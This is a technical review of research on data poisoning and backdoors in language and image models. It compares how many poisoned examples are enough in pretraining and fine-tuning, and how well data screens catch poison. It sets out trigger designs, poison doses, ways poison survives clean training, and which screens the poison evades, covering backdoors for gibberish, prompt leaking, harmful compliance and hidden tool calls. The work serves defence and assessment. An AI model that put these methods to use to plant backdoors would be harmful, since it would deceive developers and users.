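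In a companion experiment that did use gradients, the researchers computed TRAK scores separately on ten models, selected a poison set with each model's scores, and tried every set on every model. The set chosen with a model's own gradients was never the most effective one for that model, though by chance it would have been in about three of the 30 comparisons. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that influence scores are specific to a model and do not transfer, but in that case each model's own set should have had an advantage. The result fits better with the earlier finding that the scores were inaccurate even on the model that produced them.

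### Longer training on the same poison

In its main experiment on photographs, *Infusion* took a model trained on clean data for nine epochs and retrained it for one. Rosser and colleagues then started the retraining from progressively earlier points, up to a full ten-epoch run from scratch on the edited images. The effect generally shrank as the retraining grew longer.

The effect likely weakened in the longer run because the attacker calculated the edits for a nearly finished model, and more training takes the parameters further from the point where that calculation holds. Training on clean data alone was not the cause, since the edited images stayed in the training set throughout. A developer who trains from scratch on a poisoned dataset faces the ten-epoch case, so the headline result overstates the effect they would see.

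Gradient-guided poison does not always fade this way. Gradient matching succeeded against CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch for 40 epochs. The two methods differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but Geiping and colleagues designed gradient matching for new training runs, and their poison's gradient stayed aligned with the attacker's gradient throughout training.

Neither experiment tested whether the poison survives later training on clean data, such as the fine-tuning that follows a language model's pretraining. Rosser and colleagues say there is no good evidence that current attacks would survive full pretraining or the training that follows. The best figures on clean fine-tuning still come from the poison posted in web comments, which was made without gradients and lost most of its effect after the fine-tuning. Attackers could in principle extend the influence calculation to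 later stages of training and choose edits that survive them, but Rosser and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Doubling the clean data

A developer can also mix more clean examples in with the poison. Muhamed and colleagues tested this on their three small benchmarks by doubling the clean data and leaving the poison sets unchanged. For refusal, the four poisoned examples then made up about 1% of 404 examples, instead of about 2% of 204.

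The main experiments used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole dataset. The best selected sets succeeded 72% to 92% of the time, but doubling the clean data reduced success to 0% in all three tests. Developers normally use mini-batch training, in which each update uses a small random part of the data. When the researchers switched to batches of 32, some attacks still worked after the clean data was doubled, with success as high as 71% in individual runs.

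They attribute the difference to the randomness of mini-batches. The number of updates may matter as much. Both procedures passed through the data 50 times at the same learning rate, but for refusal with doubled data this gave 50 updates under full-batch training and about 650 under mini-batch training. A poisoned example supplies 1/404 of every full-batch gradient, or about 1/32 of the gradient for one mini-batch in each pass. Adding up its share over the whole run gives

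full batch, original data: 50 × 1/204 ≈ 0.25

full batch, doubled data: 50 × 1/404 ≈ 0.12

mini-batch, either dataset: 50 × 1/32 ≈ 1.56

Doubling the clean data halves the total training on each poisoned example in the first procedure and leaves it unchanged in the second. These figures are only a rough guide because they treat every update as a plain gradient step, while many optimizers rescale their steps. The clean examples get twice as much training under mini-batches, which may explain why the attack weakened in some runs. Running full-batch training for 650 updates would help separate the two explanations.

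The zeros are also weak evidence about a 1% poison fraction in general. On the larger refusal benchmark, where the fraction was also 1% (nine of 909 examples), the learned scorer's set succeeded 80% of the time after 100 passes. To find out whether dilution protects a model, an assessor should test it with the developer's own batch size and training length.

### Why one training run is not enough

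A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Geiping and colleagues warn that the same poisoned dataset may work with only some seeds, so they trained eight models on each poisoned dataset in their CIFAR-10 tests. They trained only one model per dataset in their ImageNet tests, so the eight successes in ten attempts could mean either that two of the datasets never work or that all ten work most of the time.

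The doubled-data experiment shows how misleading a single run can be. Muhamed and colleagues ran each mini-batch test with five seeds, and the results varied widely between seeds. An assessor who ran only the deterministic full-batch version would have reported that dilution eliminated the attack.

Five runs still leave much uncertainty. If a poisoned dataset produces a backdoor in a fixed share of training runs, finding none in five runs rules out only shares above 45% at 95% confidence, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Finding none in ten runs lowers the limit to 26%. The assessor should report the highest success rate as well as the average, since a developer usually deploys one trained model, and that model may be more vulnerable than average.

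Varying the seed shows how reliably a particular poison set works, but finding out whether a more dangerous set exists requires varying the poison set too.

### From open weights to closed models

Rosser and colleagues argue that open-weight models pose a particular risk because attackers could use them to calculate training-data edits that also work on proprietary systems trained on similar data. Experiments on photographs give this argument some support. Gradient matching kept most of its effect on a similar architecture, and it raised the attacker's chosen class in the rankings produced by a commercial service's model, whose internals were hidden.

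In *Infusion*, the edited stories barely changed the predictions of the language model used to calculate the edits, so transfer could not be tested usefully. Rosser and colleagues did not try the stories on a second language model. Muhamed and colleagues tested other language models, but with explicit poison and only in fine-tuning. *Winter Soldier* comes closest, since its passages planted a secret in separately trained models, but the method relied on the target's tokenizer and the tests measured only whether the secret could be detected.

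None of *Infusion*, *Witches' Brew* and *Pick Your Poison* demonstrates that text edited with an open model's gradients changes the behaviour of a separately pretrained language model in a way that survives the developer's later training.

Rosser and colleagues reply that an attacker needs only one combination that works, while a defender has to guard against all of them. This argument is more persuasive when the attacker can try many combinations and see the results, as with a commercial fine-tuning service. An attacker who plants edited documents in a future pretraining set may wait months for the model to appear, and gets few attempts. A research group could run a small version of the missing experiment. The group would edit documents using one open model, pretrain a second model with a different architecture and tokenizer on them, and then fine-tune the second model on clean instructions.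 It would compare the result over several seeds with the result of using an equal number of randomly edited documents.

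## Working out how much poisoned data is enough

People running a poisoning experiment must decide how many documents to poison, and those assessing a training set must judge whether an outsider could supply that many. Published figures are hard to compare because some papers count poisoned examples while others report a share of the examples or of the tokens. Researchers also disagree about whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data.

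### Converting a reported amount

Converting a count into a share of tokens requires the average length of the poisoned examples:

poison fraction by tokens = (poison count × tokens per poisoned example) / all training tokens

The denominator can matter even more than the unit. In the story experiment in *Infusion*, the model went about nine times through a collection of about 414 million tokens, and the edited stories came only in the final stretch. Depending on what one divides by what, the same poison gives very different fractions:

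| Division | Poison fraction |
|---|---|
| 100 stories / 64,000 in the final stretch of training | 0.16% |
| 100 stories / 2.12 million in the collection | 0.005% |
| 100 stories / about 19 million shown over nine passes | 0.0005% |
| About 1,900 replaced tokens / 414 million | 0.0005% |

The 0.16% that Rosser and colleagues report is the share of poisoned data in the part of training that included the poison. The 0.005% figure is a better guide to how much of a corpus an attacker must control.

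The February 2026 version of the paper also prints 0.03% instead of 0.33% for the cipher experiment. Counting all ten passes through the data would give 0.03%, but the paper does not use that method for its photographs.

### A fixed share of the pretraining data

Early work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned conversations between a user and an assistant made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. The researchers then aligned each model to be a helpful and harmless assistant, first by fine-tuning it on good answers and then by training it to prefer the better of two answers.

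They tried four attacks, the first three of which used a trigger:

- The model was meant to write gibberish. After alignment, poisoned models did so for up to 100% of prompts.
- The model was meant to repeat its prompt, which may contain confidential text. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack.
- The model was meant to comply with harmful requests. Unsafe answers did not measurably increase, although the triggered answers were often incoherent.
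- The model was meant to favour one product over another, or to accept a false comparison such as which of two rivers is longer. Poisoned models showed a consistent bias, but the test only compared the probabilities of two prepared answers.

Zhang and colleagues lowered the fraction only for the gibberish attack. It still worked after alignment at 0.001%, but not clearly at 0.0001%.

Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant 1 million tokens, and the experiment cannot show whether the fraction or the amount mattered. To poison a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 100 million tokens if the fraction matters, but still only 1 million if the amount does.

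### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two by using larger corpora for larger models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made 72 models in total.

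The poison was explicit, and making it required no gradients. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test for the backdoor, the researchers gave the models 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns low probability to the tokens in a text, as it does with gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

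With 100 documents, the attack failed on every model. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at all four sizes, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them had the following shares:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

The attack still worked when the poisoned fraction of the training data fell by a factor of about 22. With 250 poisoned documents, it was weakest in the smallest model, where the fraction was highest. Charts from Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, show perplexity rising by about 240 in that model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the other three.

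These results agree with the earlier ones more closely than it first appears, because the units differ. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 420,000 poisoned tokens but not with 168,000, and Zhang and colleagues' worked with 1 million but not clearly with 100,000. Both results are consistent with a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens, although the poisoned documents differed and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after alignment.

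The experiments tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so they place the threshold between 100 and 250 but no more precisely. It could differ about twofold between models without changing which runs succeeded. The training curves give finer evidence, which shows that perplexity began to climb in all the models after roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text the model had also trained on.

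Documents also vary in length. Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the training data could make that page longer. The study did not test whether one page of 420,000 tokens would work as well as 250 separate documents, and there is some reason to doubt that it would.

### How the poison is spread

The doubt comes from a second set of experiments, in which Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many poisoned examples a batch contained and how often such a batch appeared. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

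When the researchers packed the poison more densely into each batch, however, the model needed more poisoned examples. They suggest this is because the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. In an extreme case, they trained on batches of 1,024 examples that were all poisoned, and the backdoor became strong after only four steps, or 4,096 poisoned examples. This was true whether they began a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or near the end, so the clean text the model had already trained on did not protect it.

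A few hundred poisoned documents scattered across a corpus may have more effect than the same documents placed together. Attackers who post on many websites would scatter their documents this way without planning to.

### Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count:

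attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

For a success rate of 80%, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The count barely changes while the fraction falls from 3% to 0.03%.

Such formulas describe the trend better than they predict the number of examples needed in a particular case. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch into German. The formula for that model predicts that it would reach the 80% mark with 32 to 37 examples, but in the experiments it took between 50 and 90.

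The Llama experiment was also a mild test of dilution. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. As the dataset grew, they added only harmless requests, which have little to do with the behaviour the model was being poisoned to learn. The German experiment was a harder test for the attacker, because every clean example showed an English answer to an English question. The number of poisoned examples needed was again between 50 and 90, for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

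The developer's settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. In the German experiment, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually removed almost all of their effect.

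### What the constant count leaves open

Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They say more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an AI agent, might require more data. They also do not claim that their pretraining backdoors would survive a developer's alignment training.

They ran one test of whether a backdoor survives later training, and the training largely removed it. As a stand-in for safety training, they took models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples considerably weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same treatment brought the attack's success rate on Pythia close to zero. This training countered the exact behaviour the attacker had planted. A developer could do that for compliance with harmful requests, but hardly for a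 behaviour nobody suspects.

Later papers sometimes overstate what the study showed. For example, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites both the study and the 2024 work as evidence that pretraining poison survives alignment, but only the 2024 work found this.

### Equal fractions with different counts

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, reached the opposite conclusion about counts. They instructed one model to feel positively towards a target, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to ordinary prompts. They removed every answer that referred to the target and fine-tuned another model on the rest. They then asked the fine-tuned model 50 versions of a question about its favourite thing in the target's category and recorded how often it named the target.

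In their dose experiment, Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean answers in different proportions. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers was as potent as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both were 40% poisoned. They conclude that success depends on the percentage of poisoned answers, not the number, and note that this differs from what Souly and colleagues found.

This evidence is much thinner than the evidence for a constant count. It comes from one model, Gemma-3, and one target, and the researchers did not test individual comparisons for statistical significance because doing so would have taken too much computing. The choice of prompts also had a large effect, even when the count and fraction of poisoned answers stayed the same. With 5,000 poisoned answers and no clean ones, the model named the target more than 50% of the time if the prompts were very open-ended,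 but less than 20% of the time if they were moderately open-ended.

### When the count governs and when the fraction does

The two findings need not conflict, because one concerns a rare trigger and the other a general attitude. Suppose a single parameter θ controls the behaviour and starts at 0. Each poisoned example moves it 1% of the way towards 1, and each relevant clean example moves it 1% of the way towards 0.

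For a behaviour without a trigger, every clean example is relevant. After enough training, θ hovers around the poison fraction:

θ ≈ poisoned examples / all examples

It comes to 0.4 for 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 and for 4,000 out of 10,000. Now suppose θ affects only inputs that contain a trigger. The clean examples don't contain it, so they leave θ alone, and only the poison count N matters:

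θ = 1 − 0.99^N

θ reaches 0.63 with 100 poisoned examples and 0.92 with 250, regardless of the size of the clean dataset. Real models share parameters between triggered and ordinary inputs, which is probably why training on clean data slowly weakens backdoors.

The calculation also assumes that extra clean data adds training steps without making the updates from poisoned examples smaller. This is roughly true of mini-batch training but not of full-batch training, which may be why doubling the clean data defeated all three of Muhamed and colleagues' attacks, even though the attacks used triggers.

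A rare subject can act as a trigger. *Small edits, large models* (2026) examines a real campaign by a small group of volunteers who made 125 edits to Wikipedia. The edits measurably changed how language models responded on the topics they covered, even though they contained no trigger and were a negligible share of the training data. There may have been few other texts on those topics, in which case the edits were a large share of the relevant text. For a narrow subject, an assessor should therefore divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of examples on that subject, much as the share of a single class was more informative than the share of ImageNet.

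The training stage seems to matter less. Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned examples was enough in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and the dose experiment in *Phantom Transfer* also used fine-tuning. The stage mainly determines how much clean training follows the poison.

None of this shows that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough for gradient-guided attacks. The influence formula divides the effect of each edit by the size of the dataset, n, so the same edits to a dataset ten times as large should have about a tenth of the effect, other things being equal. Attacks like *Infusion* also target unmodified inputs, for which clean examples keep training the model to give the correct answer. Both points suggest that the fraction of poisoned data matters more for these attacks, but Rosser and colleagues did not test a fixed number of edits in datasets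 of different sizes.

### Replications and theory from 2026

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs in which a trigger was meant to make an AI agent based on Qwen3-4B secretly use a software tool. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when almost half the data was poisoned. Reliable backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Grouping the runs by poison fraction showed no steady trend.

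The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test of dilution than Souly and colleagues'. It confirms that the number of poisoned examples can determine whether an attack succeeds, and shows that the number needed can be more than ten times higher for another behaviour. The study also used a strict standard, counting a backdoor as successful only if it worked at least 90% of the time.

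Clean examples helped the attacker in these runs. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors appeared on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. With fewer clean examples, the behaviour was more likely to appear without the trigger and reveal the attack. Clarke and colleagues found a related benefit, in that clean examples made their hidden backdoor learnable.

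The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the kind of trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so the attacker needed no suspicious phrase, and 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) used triggers that required up to ten separate strings to appear together. With 10,000 examples, some runs failed to learn the nine-string trigger and most failed to learn the ten-string one.

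*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial explanation for why small fractions suffice. It solves a very small model exactly, where π is the poison fraction and α is the strength of the trigger, meaning how far it shifts an input. If the model's features are fixed, poison tilts the decision boundary by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger also shifts the input by α, so success depends on πα². An attacker who cuts the poison fraction to a hundredth of its original value then needs a trigger ten times as strong to compensate. If the model can learn a feature that detects the trigger, success depends on πα⁴, and the trigger only has to be about 3.2 times as strong.

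Seddik and Seddik say this is consistent with a near-constant number of poisoned examples, and their tests on small image datasets show the same advantage for models that learn features. But the theory assumes unlimited data, so it deals only with the fraction of data that is poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples. Under the theory, the 22-fold drop in the poison fraction across Souly and colleagues' models would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, but they used the same trigger throughout. The theory makes it less surprising that small fractions work, but it doesn't explain why the number of poisoned examples needed stayed the same.

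### Comparing the measured amounts

Suppose one contractor supplies 200 of the 20,000 examples in a fine-tuning set, or 1%. For a backdoor with a simple trigger, the relevant figure is the number of examples, 200. That is more than the 50 to 90 that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages, but the hidden tool calls failed with fewer than 750. For a general change of attitude, 1% is far below the 40% used in the dose experiment, although nobody has shown that 1% is safe. If the contractor's examples all concern one product that only 300 examples in the set mention, the contractor has supplied two thirds of the examples about that product.

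The table lists amounts tested, which are not necessarily the smallest that would work. Fractions refer to examples unless marked as tokens.

| Study | Aim | Stage | Poison count | Poison fraction | Effect | Gradients used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Wrong class for one photograph | Last layer only | 2 | 0.11% | 77% of photographs | Yes |
| Geiping and colleagues | Chosen class for one photograph | From scratch, ImageNet | About 640 | 0.05% | 8 of 10 cases | Yes |
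| Rosser and colleagues | Chosen class for one photograph | Last of ten passes | 100 | 0.22% | Top prediction in 37% of trials, 10% before | Yes |
| Rosser and colleagues | Wrong cipher shift | Last of ten passes | 100 | 0.33% | Answer rarely changed | Yes |
| Rosser and colleagues | One animal in place of another | End of pretraining | 100 | 0.005% of the collection | Overtook the correct animal at 0.1% of positions | Yes |
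| Bouaziz and colleagues | Detectable secret | Pretraining | About 290 passages | 0.003% of tokens | Secret detected | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining, then alignment | 1 million tokens | 0.001% of tokens | Survived alignment | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biased comparisons, no trigger | Pretraining, then alignment | 100 million tokens | 0.1% of tokens | Survived alignment | No |
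| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful compliance after a trigger | Pretraining, then alignment | 100 million tokens | 0.1% of tokens | No measurable effect | No |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | 250 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | Worked at all four model sizes | No |
| Souly and colleagues | German after a trigger | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 9% | Over 80% | No |
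| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool use after a trigger | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 | 24% to 56% | Reliable backdoors common | No |
| Draganov and colleagues | Favourable attitude, no trigger | Fine-tuning | 2,000 or 4,000 | 40% | About equal at both counts | No |

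## Screening a training set before use

A contractor who supplies 200 fine-tuning examples may be able to plant a backdoor with them, so a developer has good reason to check the examples first. A data screen removes or flags suspect training examples before the final training run. It gives each example a score, based for instance on how toxic a text is or how much an image differs from similar ones, and flags the examples whose scores pass a threshold. Two figures describe how well it works:

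recall = poisoned examples flagged / all poisoned examples

precision = poisoned examples flagged / all examples flagged

A screen's recall means little unless we also know how much clean data it discards, because a screen that flagged the whole dataset would have a recall of 100%. Most tests on gradient-guided poison use photographs. Tests on language models mostly use explicit poison or fixed triggers, so a good result there does not show that a screen would find text edited with gradients.

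### Harmful, low-quality or improbable text

The simplest screens judge each text by its content and need neither information about the attack nor access to the target model. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran LlamaGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, on several sets of 100 fine-tuning examples. It flagged 87 of 100 overtly harmful examples but none in two sets of benign-looking examples. The researchers had picked those two sets from a public instruction dataset using methods that find ordinary data likely to weaken a model's refusals.

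Developers also score fine-tuning data for quality and keep only the best, which can remove poison as a side effect. Li, Chen and colleagues mixed 100 harmful or benign-looking examples with 1,900 ordinary ones and filtered each mixture with DataMan, a small language model that rates text quality. The table shows how many of the 100 remained after filtering in two of these tests. It also shows their share of the remaining data, assuming the filter removed exactly the stated amount each time.

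| Data removed | Overtly harmful examples left | Share of remaining data | Benign-looking examples left | Share of remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5.0% | 100 | 5.0% |
| 10% | 30 | 1.7% | 95 | 5.3% |
| 30% | 6 | 0.4% | 88 | 6.3% |
| 50% | 6 | 0.6% | 88 | 8.8% |
| 70% | 6 | 1.0% | 88 | 14.7% |
| 90% | 0 | 0% | 32 | 16.0% |

Removing the lowest-rated 30% of examples eliminated most of the overtly harmful ones and most of the damage. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful, Llama-2-7B's answers to harmful requests scored 4.42 after fine-tuning on the unfiltered mixture and 2.50 after fine-tuning on the filtered one. They scored 2.28 after fine-tuning on ordinary data with the same 30% cut.

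Raising the cut from 30% to 70% was then counterproductive, because six harmful examples survived every cut in that range and their share of the remaining data more than doubled. In a separate test, another selector, Superfiltering, also raised the share of harmful examples because it removed ordinary examples faster than harmful ones.

DataMan rated the benign-looking examples higher than most ordinary data, and their share of the mixture roughly tripled, but they did little harm in these mixtures. After the 70% cut, the model scored 2.07, slightly better than the 2.18 it scored with ordinary data alone. Most of the samples that researchers had optimised to pass quality selection did pass it.

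Li, Chen and colleagues also prove a simple limit on quality screens. Suppose an attacker makes poison by editing ordinary examples, and no edit changes an example's quality score by more than δ. For any cut-off c,

share of poison scoring at least c ≥ share of clean data scoring at least c + δ

If the cut-off is 4, edits change scores by at most 0.5, and 30% of clean examples score 4.5 or more, then at least 30% of the poison will pass. The proof assumes that attackers can keep the quality score nearly constant, which is difficult. If they can, no cut-off excludes all the poison while keeping plenty of high-scoring clean data.

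Perplexity filters look for text to which a language model assigns low probability. ONION, for example, removes words that make a passage less predictable. It relies on the same signal, though it isn't strictly a training-data screen because it usually cleans the inputs to a trained model. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on Llama-2-7B with four kinds of fixed trigger and four question-answering datasets. The backdoor still succeeded more than 80% of the time in 11 of the 16 combinations and less than 10% of the time in only three. ONION also lowered accuracy on clean questions by 8 to 25 percentage points. It did worst against a writing-style trigger, which has no odd word to remove.

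Gradient-guided text, such as the jumbled passages in *Winter Soldier*, should be easier to catch this way than explicit poison, which can be fluent. Poison such as Clarke and colleagues' lists of integers contains nothing for a content filter to flag.

### Unusual positions among other examples

Other screens compare each example with the rest of the dataset. For images, they usually compare the features that a network computes from each picture.

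Deep k-NN, which Peri and colleagues published in 2020, finds the training images whose features are closest to those of a given image. It flags the image if its label differs from the most common label among these neighbours. The method is well suited to detecting feature collision, where the attacker alters a picture of a dog so that its features resemble those of an otter. The picture's neighbours should then be mostly otters, so the method would flag its "dog" label.

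Gradient matching doesn't require the poison to resemble the target photograph in this way, which probably makes it harder for Deep k-NN to detect. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested Deep k-NN on CIFAR-10 datasets with 500 poisoned images each. It found an average of 34 to 219 of them when the poison came from feature collision or a related attack, but only 19 to 56 when it came from gradient matching.

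Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for groups of images within a class. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and flags the images furthest along it. Activation clustering splits the class into two groups and flags the smaller one. Both rely on poisoned images differing from clean ones of the same class in some shared way. Neither requires an image already confirmed as poisoned, but the developer must first train a model on the suspect data to obtain the features.

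Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on gradient matching. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, spectral signatures had a recall of 97% but a precision of only 1.4%, so it must have flagged about 35,000 of the 50,000 images. Activation clustering had a recall of 93% and a precision of 2.1%, so it must have flagged about 22,000. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, 0.25% of the images were poisoned and both screens had a precision of 0.3%, hardly better than flagging images at random.

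Spectral signatures and activation clustering did little better on a fixed trigger, a small patch in the corner of the image. Their precision on CIFAR-10 was 3.6% and 2.2%, respectively. Han and colleagues tested activation clustering on four newer backdoor attacks that leave labels unchanged. It cut the success rate of one attack from 91% to 4%, but the other three still succeeded 89% to 94% of the time.

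A screen based on image frequencies (how coarse or fine the patterns in a picture are) was better at finding gradient-matching poison. In Li, Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it caught 94% of the poisoned images. It flagged about 9% of the dataset, and only 10% of the flagged images were poisoned. When the trigger was a faint pattern covering the whole picture, it found only 3% of the poisoned images. It also has no obvious counterpart for text.

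### Comparing images with verified examples

Han and colleagues' own screen, SAGE, starts from a few images that an expert has checked. Their standard set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, made up of two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. SAGE compares every other training image with these 22 and estimates whether it is poisoned:

weight of a verified image = exp(s × cosine similarity to the candidate)

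poison score = total weight of verified poisons / total weight of all verified images

The number s controls how strongly the closest matches count. SAGE removes an image if its poison score is at least 0.5. There are ten times as many clean images as poisons in the verified set, so each poison needs about ten times the weight of a clean image. With s = 13, the candidate's cosine similarity to the poisons must exceed its similarity to the clean images by about 0.18. (The paper also reports a value of 3.5 for what appears to be the same setting, which would require a difference of about 0.65.)

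The features come from a network that Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, so SAGE does not require a model trained on the suspect data. Training this network took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and screening 50,000 images took another four minutes.

SAGE was tested against gradient matching at three perturbation limits, with 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for each limit. Each version had 500 poisoned images among 50,000. The tests also included Deep k-NN and EPIC for comparison. EPIC discards images during training if their gradients are isolated from those of other images. The table gives averages.

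| Perturbation limit | Attack success rate, no screen | SAGE: poisons found | SAGE: clean images lost | Deep k-NN: poisons found | Deep k-NN: clean images lost | EPIC: poisons found | EPIC: clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 482 | 362 | 19 | 186 | 58 | 19,347 |
| 16 | 95% | 480 | 417 | 39 | 186 | 60 | 20,115 |
| 22 | 100% | 496 | 331 | 56 | 186 | 57 | 19,945 |

SAGE found at least 96% of the poison and discarded less than 1% of the clean images. Larger perturbations strengthened the attack but made the poison slightly easier for Deep k-NN to find. SAGE found almost all of the poison at every perturbation limit.

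After SAGE, the attack succeeded in at most 5% of trials. It succeeded in only 5% to 10% after Deep k-NN or EPIC, although both left most of the poison in place. Part of the drop in attack success may have another cause. Models trained without a screen classified about 95% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for those trained after any of the screens. Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the images, far too few to lower accuracy by five points. Han and colleagues may therefore have also trained the screened models differently, which could have weakened the attack. The number of poisons found is more reliable than the attack's success rate because it does not depend on this later training.

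A difference in training cannot be the whole explanation. Another screen, Meta-Sift, found about as many poisoned images as Deep k-NN and left models with similar accuracy, but the attack still succeeded in 20% to 60% of trials. The attack's success may depend more on which poisoned images a screen removes than on how many.

SAGE's main weakness is that someone has to find the first two poisons. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose labels still looked correct. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a developer checking at random would need to inspect about 200 to come across two poisons, and about 1,400 to find two if they recognise only 14% of them. A forensic expert might recognise more, but would still need a reason to inspect the images.

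When Han and colleagues chose the clean images at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class, SAGE discarded about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images and needed about five verified poisons to reach similar recall.

The results were weaker in other settings. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisons made by an attack that surrounds the target photograph in feature space. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10% over 20 trials. Against the four newer backdoors on CIFAR-10, SAGE reduced success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. All these tests used natural photographs, and Han and colleagues say that other kinds of data would need separate tests.

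### Isolated and scattered gradients

An example's gradient measures how training on it would change the model, so in principle gradients can reveal poisoned examples that look ordinary. The EPIC method assumes that the gradients of effective poisons are separated from those of other examples. It needs no verified examples, but it has to run throughout training.

This assumption failed for gradient matching. EPIC discarded about 40% of the training set but found only about 12% of the poison, whereas discarding the same number of images at random would have removed about 40%. One possible reason is that the attacker made all the poisoned images for the same purpose, so their gradients are similar and lie close together instead of being isolated. Against feature collision and the related attack, EPIC found 374 to 481 of the 500 poisons while discarding about 18% of the dataset. These figures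 come from Han and colleagues, who were promoting a rival screen.

GradSentry uses a different property of gradients and was designed for language models. The gradient for a model's output layer is a large table of numbers, which a standard calculation can break down into separate directions of change. A singular value gives the strength of each direction. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, σ₁ to σ₁₆, and measures how evenly the gradient is spread over them:

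pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

spectral entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

The result is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, while a poisoned one must both preserve the normal task and train the response to the trigger. The poisoned example's gradient should therefore be more spread out. GradSentry places its threshold in the gap between the low-entropy and high-entropy groups, or at about 0.7 if it finds no clear gap.

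This screening method needs only the model the developer plans to fine-tune and doesn't require an earlier training run or known poisoned examples. For a model with 7 billion parameters, screening takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or 6 to 14 hours for a million examples.

In the same 16 tests on Llama-2-7B, with 10% of the data poisoned, GradSentry found every poisoned example and reduced the attack success rate to zero. The reported scores for one dataset, WebQA, imply that only 54% to 58% of the examples it discarded were poisoned, so it also lost about 8% to 10% of the clean examples. GraCeFul, an earlier screen that groups examples by their gradients, missed about 11% of the poison on WebQA but flagged almost no clean examples. The backdoor still failed every time on WebQA after GraCeFul's screening, so a screen does not always have to find all the poison.

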